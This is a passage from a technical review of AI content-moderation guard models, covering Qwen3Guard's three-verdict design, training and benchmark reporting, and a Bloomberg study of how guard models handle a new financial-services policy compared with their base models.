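ShieldGemma 2 flagged harmful and harmless images at almost the same rate, so its verdicts were no better than chance. Qwen3-VL, a general model not specifically trained for moderation, caught about half of the harmful images with the same policy. Shieldstral, which is smaller than ShieldGemma 2, caught 44%, so size alone can't explain ShieldGemma 2's failure.

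The test changed more than the harm categories, though. ShieldGemma 2 was trained on one short guideline per question, but Zhu and colleagues gave it ten categories at once, along with several paragraphs of instructions. Many of the images also depend on written text, and Google's team had said that harm arising from the combination of text and pictures was outside the model's scope. Asking ten separate questions and taking the highest score would have been closer to Google's design and shown how much of the failure came from the format of the policy.

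## Qwen3Guard: a third verdict instead of a changeable policy

Qwen3Guard labels each text "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and the operator chooses whether controversial texts count as unsafe. Operators with different policies can therefore make the whole filter stricter or looser, but they can't write their own guidelines or add a rule.

Qwen (2025) released the models with a technical report on September 23, 2025. They come in three sizes, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each size has a generative version, which judges a complete message, and a streaming version, which judges a reply while the chatbot is still writing it.

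### Nine fixed categories

The generative version writes the verdict on its first line and the category on its second. For replies, it also writes whether the chatbot refused, on a third line. The categories are violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal information, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics, copyright violation and, for prompts only, jailbreaks. Some are very broad; unethical acts, for example, includes hate speech, insults, stereotypes, threats and defamation.

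The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* defines each category in a sentence or two, but the model's prompt gives only their names. The prompt's "safety policy" section explains only the three verdicts, so the model must rely on its training to determine what counts as "Unethical Acts".

An operator could edit the prompt, since it is ordinary text. But the Qwen team describe no training with altered category lists, and the model card offers no option for a custom category. The card's sample code searches the output for the nine category names, so it would miss a tenth even if the model wrote one. The team list the lack of "policy-adaptive mechanisms" among the model's limitations.

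Operators get two modes instead:

| Verdict | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Allowed | Allowed |
| Controversial | Blocked | Allowed |
| Unsafe | Blocked | Blocked |

Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3Guard*, a copy of the release post, presents this as a way to support "flexible safety policies" for different uses. It works if the operator's policy differs from Qwen's mainly in how cautious it is. The charity that permits advice on safer drug doses can use loose mode if Qwen3Guard labels the question about MDMA "controversial", but loose mode also lets through every controversial text about violence or self-harm. If the label is "unsafe", both modes block the question. Neither mode helps the furniture shop, because a remark about a competitor's sofas is presumably safe in both.

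For the same reason, Qwen3Guard can give the same text opposite verdicts under two policies only if it labels the text controversial and the operator switches modes when the policy changes.

Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, a paper on a rival guard model, object that operators have to accept or reject all controversial content at once. That is true of the two modes, but the model's output also names a category, so an operator's own software could block controversial texts about self-harm and allow controversial texts about politics. With three settings for each of nine categories (block nothing, block only unsafe texts, or block both unsafe and controversial texts), there are $3^9 = 19{,}683$ combinations. None of them adds or divides a category, so a site can't use them to ban insults while permitting stereotypes.

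This workaround also depends on the model predicting the right category. The Qwen team tested this on unsafe texts they had labelled by hand and reported good results for most categories other than copyright, which was rare.

Wang and Li also complain that operators can't set a threshold, because the model outputs words instead of a score. This seems too strong. Software could read the model's probabilities for "Safe", "Controversial" and "Unsafe" when it writes the verdict, much as researchers do with Llama Guard. Mozilla.ai's software uses a cruder method, converting the three verdicts to risk scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, according to its documentation page *qwen3 guard*.

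### How two models create the "controversial" label

The Qwen team trained Qwen3Guard on more than 1.19 million examples, over 100 times as many as Meta used for the first Llama Guard. About 41% are prompts and 59% are replies. Chinese accounts for 27% of the data and English for 22%, and the team used a translation model to add 15 more languages.

Language models generated many of the prompts from a detailed version of the taxonomy, starting from seed examples and keyword lists. The team also paired unsafe prompts with safe ones of the same form, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake". Chatbots rarely write unsafe replies, so the team used models without safety training to generate them. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels, reaching an F1 above 0.9 on a human-labelled sample.

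The bomb and cake pair stops the model from associating the word "make" with danger. But the bomb is always unsafe and the cake is always safe, so the pair doesn't train the model to use a policy.

Few examples started out as controversial, since the idea is vague and neither people nor models produced many. The team created the label in four steps:

1. Split the training data into two halves, A and B.
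2. Train two models on half A, one with extra safe examples and the other with extra unsafe examples.
3. Run both models on half B, and label a text "controversial" if they disagree about it.
4. Swap the halves and repeat.

Afterwards they used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to help correct errors in the labels.

The report contradicts itself on which of the two models is stricter. It first describes an experiment in which doubling the share of safe examples made a model more permissive. A few lines later, it says that the "strict" model was the one with extra safe examples and that it tends to answer "unsafe".

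The first statement is almost certainly the correct one. Suppose the wording of a text is 1.5 times as likely to occur among unsafe examples as among safe ones. An ideal classifier multiplies that ratio by the ratio of unsafe to safe examples in its training data:

| Safe to unsafe examples | Odds of "unsafe" | Probability of "unsafe" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 3 to 1 | 0.75 | Unsafe |
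| 1 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.60 | Unsafe |
| 2 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.43 | Safe |

So extra safe examples should make a model flag less text. The mistake is probably in the description, not the data. It wouldn't change which texts get the controversial label, because that depends only on whether the two models disagree.

By the same arithmetic, if the team had used the ratios in the first and last rows, an ideal pair of models would disagree about any text that a balanced model scores between 0.33 and 0.67. "Controversial" is therefore roughly the middle band of a single score, and the two modes are two thresholds built into the labels. The team chose the actual ratios by testing on a validation set, and the report doesn't give them.

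Qwen3Guard's third verdict has a practical advantage over moving Llama Guard's threshold, which changes few verdicts. Qwen3Guard learned to label cases between safe and unsafe separately, and switching modes changes its results a lot.

But operators don't necessarily disagree about the texts that Qwen's models label borderline. The label comes from two models that learned the same policy from the same examples and differ only in how readily they label a text unsafe. If both label a text unsafe, it stays unsafe, even if many reasonable organisations would permit it. A label based on disagreement between operators would have required judging each text under several different policies.

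### The streaming version

Most guard models check only complete replies, which is awkward when the chatbot shows its words as it writes them. An operator could rerun the generative version every few words, but it would have to reprocess the growing reply each time. The streaming version processes each token once, as it arrives.

It does this with small classifiers attached to the last layer of Qwen3, the base model. For each token, Qwen3 computes a list of numbers, $h$, that represents the text so far. The classifier for replies computes:

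$$x = \text{LayerNorm}(W_{\text{pre}}\,h)$$

$$y_{\text{risk}} = \text{softmax}(W_{\text{risk}}\,x) \qquad y_{\text{cat}} = \text{softmax}(W_{\text{cat}}\,x)$$

Each $W$ is a grid of learned weights, LayerNorm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. $y_{\text{risk}}$ contains a probability for each of the three verdicts, and $y_{\text{cat}}$ contains one for each category. A parallel classifier evaluates the user's prompt after the prompt's last token.

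Adding a category to the streaming version would require new weights and labelled examples, as in OpenAI's moderation API, because $W_{\text{cat}}$ has a fixed number of outputs. The category probabilities also have to add up to 1, so if the model flags an unfamiliar kind of text, it has to assign that text to an existing category. The generative version outputs ordinary words, so it could in principle write the name of a new category.

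The streaming version's training doesn't bring in another policy either, because the model learned its boundary largely from the generative version. To find the point where a reply becomes unsafe, the team cut the reply off after each token and had several language models continue it. If the generative Qwen3Guard classified at least 85% of the continuations as unsafe or controversial, and a larger Qwen model also classified the text up to that point as unsafe, the team labelled that token and everything after it with the verdict for the whole reply.

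On 813 replies in which people had marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence, the streaming version's first flag fell within that sentence about 86% of the time. The team count a reply as flagged only after two flagged tokens in a row, so that a single odd token doesn't stop the chatbot. The streaming version's F1 scores are on average around two points lower than the generative version's.

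### The published averages choose the mode after the test

The Qwen team reports average F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for seven English prompt datasets. The three generative Qwen3Guard models score 88.1, 89.3 and 90.0, from smallest to largest. The best competitor, PolyGuard-Qwen, a guard model with 7 billion parameters, scores 87.0.

But each Qwen3Guard average uses whichever mode scored higher on each dataset. The team disclose this in a note below the results. For the 8B model, the sum is:

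| Dataset | Strict | Loose | Better mode | PolyGuard-Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 71.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 74.1 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 91.4 | 90.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 86.1 | 86.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.9 | 88.1 |
| Total | 603.6 | 604.1 | 630.0 | 609.0 |
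| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 | 90.0 | 87.0 |

The 8B model scores slightly below PolyGuard-Qwen in either fixed mode. The smaller models also score below it. The 0.6B model averages 84.7 in strict mode and 84.6 in loose mode, and the 4B model averages 85.6 in strict mode and 86.2 in loose mode. Choosing the mode separately for each dataset adds between 3 and 4 points at every size, while going from the smallest model to the largest in a fixed mode adds less than 2.

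Wang and Li average the two modes separately, using the same scores without HarmBench. They get 83.9 for strict mode, 84.3 for loose mode and 85.1 for PolyGuard-Qwen, so the order is the same.

The team can reasonably respond that an operator knows whether their policy is strict or permissive and would set the mode accordingly. Across all three model sizes, loose mode is also consistently better on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, and strict mode is better on the other five datasets. With the wrong mode, the 8B model scores 14 points lower on ToxicChat and 15 lower on Aegis, so even a small labelled sample would usually be enough to pick the right mode.

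Still, the comparison uses the better of two results for Qwen3Guard on each dataset, while its competitors get only one. This is a milder form of the "optimal F1" that Google reported for ShieldGemma. A fairer comparison would have tested every guard model at a low and a high threshold and used the better result for each. PolyGuard-Qwen might then have gained several points as well.

The choice of mode matters much less for replies. Across seven English datasets, the 8B model averages 83.6 in strict mode and 82.4 in loose mode, compared with 79.9 for WildGuard, the best competitor. One of the seven is the Qwen team's own set of reasoning traces (the working that some models write before they answer), but without it, strict mode still leads the best competitor by about 2 points.

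The team suggest that policies disagree more about prompts than about replies because dataset makers treat borderline prompts differently. Some allow them because they expect the chatbot to answer safely, while others want to block them before the chatbot sees them. Judging a reply takes less guesswork because the chatbot has already answered.

In other languages, a fixed mode can do very badly. On RTP-LX, a set of prompts in 40 languages, the 8B model averages 85.0 in strict mode. The report gives no average for loose mode, but its scores by language average about 49. In a later multilingual comparison, loose mode did better. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), on a guard model that accepts new categories at run time, lists the 8B model at 87.1 in loose mode and 78.9 in strict mode. An operator who set the mode once, based on one of these comparisons, could get poor results on the other.

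Scores on public datasets may also overstate the model's accuracy. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* found in November 2025 that the 8B model's accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on 145 unpublished ones.

### Removing the third verdict

The Qwen team also trained a 4B model with only two verdicts, safe and unsafe. On the same seven prompt datasets, the average F1 scores are:

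| Version of the 4B model | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Two verdicts | 85.8 |
| Three verdicts, strict mode | 85.6 |
| Three verdicts, loose mode | 85.1 |
| Three verdicts, better mode for each dataset | 89.4 |

In a fixed mode, the third verdict doesn't improve the model on prompts and may make it slightly worse. The whole gain comes from switching between modes, and it is largest on the two permissive datasets, where loose mode raises F1 from 71.1 to 80.9 on ToxicChat and from 70.2 to 80.2 on OpenAI Moderation. Strict mode raises F1 from 86.1 to 90.9 on Aegis. On Aegis 2.0, the model with two verdicts beats both modes.

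On replies, strict mode averages 83.1 even without switching, slightly above the two-verdict model's 82.2. Most of the difference comes from the reasoning traces.

The 10-point gain on prompts is large for datasets that researchers have used for years. It also supports the team's argument that much of the apparent error on these datasets is disagreement about strictness. A model with only two verdicts applies one level of caution, so it will seem too lenient on one dataset and too strict on another.

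However, the experiment lacks a control that tests the two-verdict model at a high and a low threshold. Those thresholds might have recovered much of the 3.6 points if "controversial" is roughly the middle band of one score, or very little if the model's scores are as extreme as Llama Guard's. Without that comparison, it's hard to say whether the third verdict is better than an ordinary adjustable threshold, and it certainly takes more work to train.

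None of this tests a new category. ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation are more permissive than Qwen's policy, and loose mode handles that well. Loose mode wouldn't help with a dataset that was stricter about drugs and more relaxed about sex, unless the operator's software also used the category names.

### Political content in Chinese

One of the Qwen team's comparisons involves a kind of harm that most other guard models don't list. Qwen3Guard's category "Politically Sensitive Topics" covers deliberately creating or spreading false information about government actions, historical events or public figures. The team built their own Chinese test set for it, PolST, with 1,412 prompts (862 harmful) and 4,038 replies (2,019 harmful). The F1 scores are:

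| | Prompts | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| NemoGuard 8B | 5.7 | 26.3 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 13.0 | 17.5 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 15.3 | 21.4 |
| WildGuard 7B | 17.8 | 17.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 18.9 | 22.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 19.8 | 28.0 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 48.3 | 46.5 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 72.3 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 88.6 | 90.4 |
| Flagging everything | 75.8 | 66.7 |

The last row follows from the share of harmful texts. All the other guard models score far below it because they miss most of the harmful texts. NemoGuard's F1 of 5.7 means that it caught only about 3% of the harmful prompts, and Llama Guard 4 caught about 10%, assuming that both models' flags were at least as accurate as random ones.

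In loose mode, Qwen3Guard also scores lower on prompts than a filter that flags everything, at all three sizes. The model evidently labels many of the harmful prompts in its developers' own test set as only controversial, so an operator who chose loose mode for other reasons would let them through.

The result looks like evidence that guard models fail on new harms, because ShieldGemma has no political guideline and the election and defamation categories in Llama Guard 3 and 4 only partly overlap with Qwen's. How strong that evidence is depends on what the other models had in their prompts, which the Qwen3Guard report doesn't specify. The report names the models and datasets and mentions that the English tests generally follow WildGuard's set-up, but it doesn't mention giving any of the other models Qwen's definition of political content.

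If the models ran with their default policies, many of their "wrong" verdicts were correct under those policies. For example, a false story about a historical event is usually safe under ShieldGemma's six guidelines. The low scores would then show that the policies don't cover political misinformation, which is already clear from reading them. If the models were given the definition and still scored this low, that would be a serious failure to generalise. Default policies seem more likely, because a team that had written a custom prompt for each competitor would probably have mentioned it.

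The comparison would be easy to repeat with the definition added, at least for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which accept written guidelines. However, PolST is an in-house set, and the team give no download link for it, though they do for their reasoning traces and the replies they used to test the streaming version.

Qwen3Guard's own score isn't evidence of generalisation either, because the model was trained on this category and the same organisation wrote the definition and built the test. Llama Guard's high scores on Meta's test data have a similar limitation. Qwen3Guard's score does show that training on a category can produce a very large improvement, even in the smallest model, which scores 84.3 on prompts in strict mode.

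An outside test suggests that the model also learned to flag more political content than its written definition covers. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested guard models on 665 prompts from Taiwan, about 532 of them safe. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard 8B wrongly flagged 21 of the safe prompts, three times as many as in loose mode, and 18 of the 21 were about politics. One asked the chatbot to play Taiwan's president and give a neutral statement on the war between Russia and Ukraine. Qwen's definition doesn't seem to forbid this request, which might be sensitive in some places but isn't deliberate false information.

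The category's name may be partly responsible, because the prompt gives the heading "Politically Sensitive Topics" without its definition, and a neutral statement about the war fits that heading. The labels may also have been broader than the definition, since Qwen models assigned most of them. Either way, an operator who read only the published policy would have expected these prompts to pass.

The Taiwanese operator could use loose mode, which removes about two thirds of the false alarms but also catches fewer of the unsafe prompts. It could also use software that ignores flags in the political category. That might remove most of the false alarms, if the model named that category when it flagged them, but it would also remove all protection against political misinformation. Chu and colleagues instead fine-tuned a different guard model, Llama Guard 3 8B, on Taiwanese prompts that they had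 labelled under their own standard. Its F1 on their test rose from 0.676 to 0.965, and a version trained on only 1,078 prompts reached 0.956. Some of that gain comes from learning local slang, which Llama Guard 3 had often missed, so the gain doesn't measure only how well fine-tuning changes what the model counts as unsafe.

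## The Bloomberg study: guard models against their own base models

*Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* (Liu, Baldini and colleagues, 2026) compares each guard model with its own base model on the same texts and the same policy. The base model is a control for the difficulty of the data. A guard model may score worse on a new policy because the texts are subtler or the unsafe ones rarer, which would make any classifier do worse. If the guard model's score falls and the base model's doesn't, the fine-tuning is the likely cause.

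The study came from Bloomberg, the financial data company, and appeared in July 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. Its main unseen policy covers financial services. Four of its six authors had published that policy a year earlier with other Bloomberg colleagues and tested it on several guard models.

### Rules for a financial chatbot

*Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) bases the policy on the legal duties of investment firms, brokers and the companies that sell them software. Some of the policy's categories are familiar, such as personal information and defamation. Another, Social Media Headline Risk, groups together violence, weapons, drugs, self-harm and anything else that would embarrass a company in the press.

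Other categories are rules specific to a domain. Financial Services Impartiality covers advice on what to trade, so "Should I buy SPY (a fund that tracks the US stock market) today?" counts as unsafe. Confidential Disclosure covers questions about a company's unannounced products. Even within finance, these rules depend on the firm. The SPY question is less of a risk for a wealth manager, whose business is giving investment advice, than for a software vendor.

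To collect data, people with backgrounds in security, engineering and finance attacked several question-answering systems. This gave 10,400 user inputs, 5,898 of them unsafe. Experts also wrote 649 ordinary business questions that no filter should flag. Gehrmann and colleagues ran each guard model with its default policy, and then with a prompt expanded to cover the financial categories:

| | F1, default | F1, expanded | Ordinary questions flagged, default | Ordinary questions flagged, expanded |
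|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| NVIDIA's Aegis guard model | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.0% | 32.8% |

Flagging every input would have given an F1 of 0.72, so all of these scores are poor. The new text made the first Llama Guard worse and barely changed Llama Guard 3, whose recall on Financial Services Impartiality went from 0.32 to 0.35. ShieldGemma's recall on that category rose from 0.00 to 0.73, but it also flagged a third of the ordinary business questions, which would make it useless as a filter.

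Gehrmann and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning had tied each guard model to its own taxonomy. They didn't test the base models, so they couldn't rule out that the financial data was just difficult.

### The models and the test sets

Liu and colleagues tested five guard models: Llama Guard 3 in its 1B and 8B versions, ShieldGemma 2B and 9B, and IBM's Granite Guardian 8B. They paired each with an instruction-tuned model (a general model trained to follow instructions) of the same family and size. Every test was of prompt classification, on six datasets:

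| Dataset | Prompts | Categories | Policy | Includes safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 1,964 | 12 | Seen | Yes |
| AILuminate | 1,204 | 14 | Seen | No |
| Do-Not-Answer | 939 | 12 | Mixed | No |
| Financial risk | 2,333 | 8 | Unseen | Yes |
| MedSafetyBench | 900 | 9 | Unseen | No |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 4,395 | 11 | Mixed | No |

AILuminate is the MLCommons benchmark. Do-Not-Answer contains requests that a chatbot should refuse. The harms range from familiar ones, such as illegal activity, to less common ones, such as treating the chatbot as a human. MedSafetyBench is based on principles of medical ethics, and AIR-Bench is based on government regulations and company policies.

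Liu and colleagues use "seen" loosely, for policies close to the MLCommons taxonomy, on which Meta trained Llama Guard 3. Google trained ShieldGemma on its own six guidelines, so for that model most Aegis 2.0 categories are renamed.

The financial set is an updated version of the 2025 data, without the categories for irrelevant questions and prompt injection. Scores on it are much higher. Llama Guard 3 8B has a recall of 0.55, compared with 0.23 for Llama Guard 3 in the earlier study. By a rough calculation, dropping those categories would have raised the earlier figure only to about 0.28, so the texts or the prompts must have changed as well. Because scores vary so much between the two versions, a guard model's score on this dataset is hard to interpret without a comparison.

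### The safe/unsafe decision

These are the F1 scores for each pair:

| Model | Aegis 2.0 | Financial risk | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.73 | 0.58 | −0.15 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.72 | 0.54 | −0.18 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.77 | 0.65 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.83 | 0.81 | −0.02 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.84 | 0.65 | −0.19 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 0.82 | 0.81 | −0.01 |
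| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.84 | 0.70 | −0.14 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 0.84 | 0.80 | −0.04 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.85 | 0.83 | −0.02 |
| Granite 8B Instruct | 0.83 | 0.86 | +0.03 |

Llama Guard 3 8B and both ShieldGemma models lost between 0.12 and 0.19, while their base models lost at most 0.04. The financial set evidently isn't much harder for a competent general model. Fine-tuning seems to have reduced these three guard models' ability to apply a new policy.

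The smallest pair shows why the control matters. Llama 3.2 1B Instruct flags almost everything, with a recall of 0.98 on both sets, but its F1 still fell by 0.18 because unsafe prompts are rarer in the financial set. Its precision implies that they make up at most about 38% of that set, and probably about 57% of Aegis 2.0. A drop of that size can therefore come entirely from a difference in the share of unsafe prompts. At 1B, the guard model is also slightly ahead of the base model, although Liu and colleagues write that the base model consistently wins.

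Precision and recall make the result for the 8B Llama pair clearer:

| Financial risk | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 0.93 | 0.72 |

Out of 100 unsafe queries, Llama Guard 3 8B misses 45 and its base model misses 17. About the same share of each model's flags are false alarms. A lower threshold probably wouldn't fix Llama Guard's recall without making it less precise than its base model, because lowering the threshold usually reduces precision, and the two models' precision is already about equal. Nearly everything ShieldGemma 2B flags is unsafe, so a lower threshold might close much of the gap with its own base model. The paper doesn't report AUPRC, which would have helped settle whether the thresholds explain these gaps.

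The guard models don't have much of an advantage on the seen policy either. On Aegis 2.0, Llama Guard 3 8B has a lower F1 than its base model, but it raises fewer false alarms, with precision of 0.93 against 0.77. An operator whose users complain about blocked messages may well prefer the guard model.

Some figures in the paper's text don't match its tables. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the text gives F1 scores of 0.76 and 0.62, but the table has 0.77 and 0.65. The table's F1 scores agree with the precision and recall printed next to them, so they are more likely to be right.

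### How clean is the control?

The models in each pair differ in their prompts as well as in fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues ran each guard model with its developers' template and inserted the new policy. They gave the base models a prompt that NVIDIA's team had written for Aegis 2.0, with all the categories in one list. ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian answered a separate question for each category, and the text counted as unsafe if any answer was "Yes". This should lead to more flags, but ShieldGemma flagged too few texts.

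The Llama pairs are also mismatched, because the paper's appendix describes Llama Guard 3 as fine-tuned from the plain Llama models, but the comparison uses the instruction-tuned ones. Part of the gap could come from instruction training that Llama Guard 3 never had. This doesn't apply to ShieldGemma, which the appendix says started from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2, and its gaps are just as large.

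The team also generated all outputs with some randomness and reported no error bars. With roughly 850 unsafe queries in the financial set, each recall figure has a standard error of up to about 0.017. The 0.16 gap between Llama Guard 3 8B and its base model is far too large to be noise, but the 0.03 gap between Granite Guardian and its base model might be noise.

### Which financial rules the guard models missed

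The breakdown by category shows the share of unsafe queries that each model labelled "safe":

| Category | Llama Guard 3 8B | ShieldGemma 9B | Granite Guardian 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Services Impartiality | 63% | 32% | 74% | 39% |
| Confidential Disclosure | 61% | 74% | 27% | 30% |
| Counterfactual Narrative | 74% | 41% | 49% | 29% |
| Defamation | 47% | 69% | 16% | 0% |
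| Inappropriate Language | 73% | 30% | 3% | 0% |
| Financial Services Misconduct | 29% | 25% | 10% | 2% |
| Personal information | 23% | 27% | 9% | 13% |
| Social Media Headline Risk | 20% | 18% | 5% | 1% |

Counterfactual Narrative covers questions with a false premise, such as one that asks how a named person caused the opioid crisis.

The guard models did best on personal information, headline risk and misconduct. The first two are mostly categories from their training under new names, and misconduct includes bribery and fraud, which most policies would class as crimes. The guard models did worse on rules that forbid ordinary-looking questions. The base model also struggled with these rules, so their difficulty explains part of the weaker results.

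Familiarity with a category doesn't fully explain the results, however. Defamation is one of Llama Guard 3's own categories, but the model missed 47% of the defamatory queries, while its base model caught them all. The financial policy's definition of defamation includes speculative or unverified claims, so it may be broader than the one Llama Guard 3 learned.

The base model isn't ready for a financial firm to use as a filter, because it wrongly flagged safe queries under Financial Services Impartiality 142 times, compared with 82 for Llama Guard 3 8B. ShieldGemma 9B did so 146 times but had no false positives in the other seven categories. Its errors fit the 2025 result, in which ShieldGemma learned to catch requests for trading advice but also flagged many normal business questions.

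### Category naming

The base models' advantage mostly disappears when the task is to name the violated category. These F1 scores count only the unsafe texts:

| Model | Aegis 2.0 | Do-Not-Answer | Financial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
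| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Granite 8B Instruct | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

On the financial set, the guard model scores higher than its base model in four of the five pairs, mostly by a small margin. Llama Guard 3 8B scores slightly higher on this set than on Aegis 2.0 (0.53 versus 0.51), though the paper's text describes a decline from 0.47 to 0.38. On Do-Not-Answer, the base model scores higher in every pair.

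So Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma can still match many financial queries to the right new category. Compared with their base models, they are mainly worse at labeling unfamiliar violations "unsafe", as in the JP Morgan example.

### Granite Guardian's high score

Granite Guardian is the only guard model with 8B or more parameters that kept nearly all of its F1 on the financial set. Its design resembles ShieldGemma's. In *Granite Guardian*, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) give the model the message and one risk definition and ask for "Yes" or "No". To compute the score, they add up the probabilities of each answer's variants, such as "yes" and "Yes", among the 20 most likely tokens.

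The training data covers more kinds of judgement than other guard models' data. It starts with 7,000 of Anthropic's red-teaming prompts, paired with new replies and labelled by people for harms such as social bias, violence and unethical behaviour. The team added synthetic harmful prompts and jailbreaks, as well as examples for chatbots that answer from retrieved documents, where the question is whether a reply follows from the document. A reply that gets a date in the document wrong is harmless under most definitions but counts as a risk here, so the model can't judge such examples by a general sense of harm.

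The category scores suggest that this variety did not teach Granite Guardian to read definitions. On the financial set, its recall for category naming is 0.73 and its precision is 0.15, so it named about five categories, out of eight, for every one that applied. On Aegis 2.0 it named between six and seven out of twelve. It seems to detect that a text is harmful and then answer "Yes" to most of the definitions it is given.

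Granite Guardian missed few cases of fraud, bribery or insults, which a model can recognize with a general sense of harm. Recognizing requests for trading advice takes more than that, and Granite Guardian missed 74% of them, more than Llama Guard 3 or ShieldGemma 9B did. Its overall F1 of 0.83 doesn't show this serious failure on the clearest domain rule in the test.

Do-Not-Answer isn't a fair test of how Granite Guardian handles new categories, because Padhi and colleagues adapted the taxonomy for their synthetic prompts from that dataset. Granite Guardian's recall on it was 0.76, while the other guard models scored between 0.39 and 0.51. In their own comparison of guard models, Padhi and colleagues gave ShieldGemma only the guideline on dangerous content, even for datasets that include sexual and hateful text. This would lower ShieldGemma's F1, which was 0.404 for the 9B model, compared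 with 0.758 for Granite Guardian 8B.

According to IBM's model card for Granite Guardian 3.1 8B, the version in the Bloomberg study, custom definitions "require testing". In its documentation for a later version, IBM uses an easy worked example, applying a rule against personal information to a message that contains a social security number.

IBM has since put more emphasis on custom rules. *Granite Guardian 4.1*, its description of the April 2026 release, advertises user-defined criteria that can be as unrelated to harm as "All lines must start with a capital letter". On a test that combines several such constraints, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on texts that meet the criteria and texts that don't) rose from 0.458 in version 3.3 to 0.844, while F1 on safety datasets fell from 0.81 to 0.79. These results suggest that a guard model can learn to follow arbitrary written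 criteria with little loss in its ability to detect harm. The release gives no figures on whether this carries over to a rule about trading advice.

### Ordinary fine-tuning on one policy

Comparing finished guard models leaves many differences uncontrolled, such as their training data and templates. Liu and colleagues therefore also trained two small models themselves, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B Instruct, on the 24,096 training prompts of Aegis 2.0. The policy in the prompt was the same every time. The F1 scores for category naming before and after were:

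| | Aegis 2.0 | AILuminate | Do-Not-Answer | Financial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, untuned | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Llama 1B, trained on Aegis 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 2B, untuned | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 2B, trained on Aegis 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

Training made both models good at naming Aegis categories and nearly incapable of naming financial ones. They also scored very low on AILuminate, which mostly covers the same harms as Aegis 2.0 under a different list of categories, so the failure isn't limited to new harms.

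The models may have memorised the category codes instead of looking them up. On Do-Not-Answer, the trained Llama model had an F1 of 0.76 for illegal activity, whose code, S3, is also the code for criminal planning in Aegis 2.0. It scored 0.04 or less on all the other categories, including hate speech and adult content, which have different codes in the two lists. AILuminate fits this explanation less well, because its published list shares several codes with Aegis 2.0. Shuffling the codes during training, as Meta did for the first Llama Guard, would prevent this memorisation.

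Training hurt the safe/unsafe decision less. On the financial set, it lowered Gemma's F1 from 0.81 to 0.75 but raised Llama's from 0.54 to 0.71, because the trained Llama model no longer flagged nearly everything.

The model's F1 of 0.71 is higher than that of Llama Guard 3 8B or ShieldGemma 9B, even though the model can name almost none of the financial categories and missed 92% of the requests for trading advice. A 1B model that has learned one general safety policy can reach 0.71 on this set by catching the queries that look harmful under any policy, so an F1 of around 0.7 is not evidence that a guard model used the financial rules.

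### Augmented Policy Training

Liu and colleagues' remedy, Augmented Policy Training, changes the policies in the training data while leaving the prompts alone. Category deletion removes between one and five categories at random and renumbers the rest. Guideline editing changes the policy so that a safe prompt becomes unsafe. Three of the paper's examples, shortened:

| Prompt | Change to the policy | Original target | New target |
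|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether injecting drugs gives a quicker high | Delete Sexual and Guns, so that drugs move from S5 to S3 | unsafe, S5 | unsafe, S3 |
| Asks for perverse words to call someone | Extend Harassment to forbid lists of insults | safe | unsafe, S10 |
| Asks whether humans may eat any animal | Add a category on the ethical treatment of animals | safe | unsafe, S13 |

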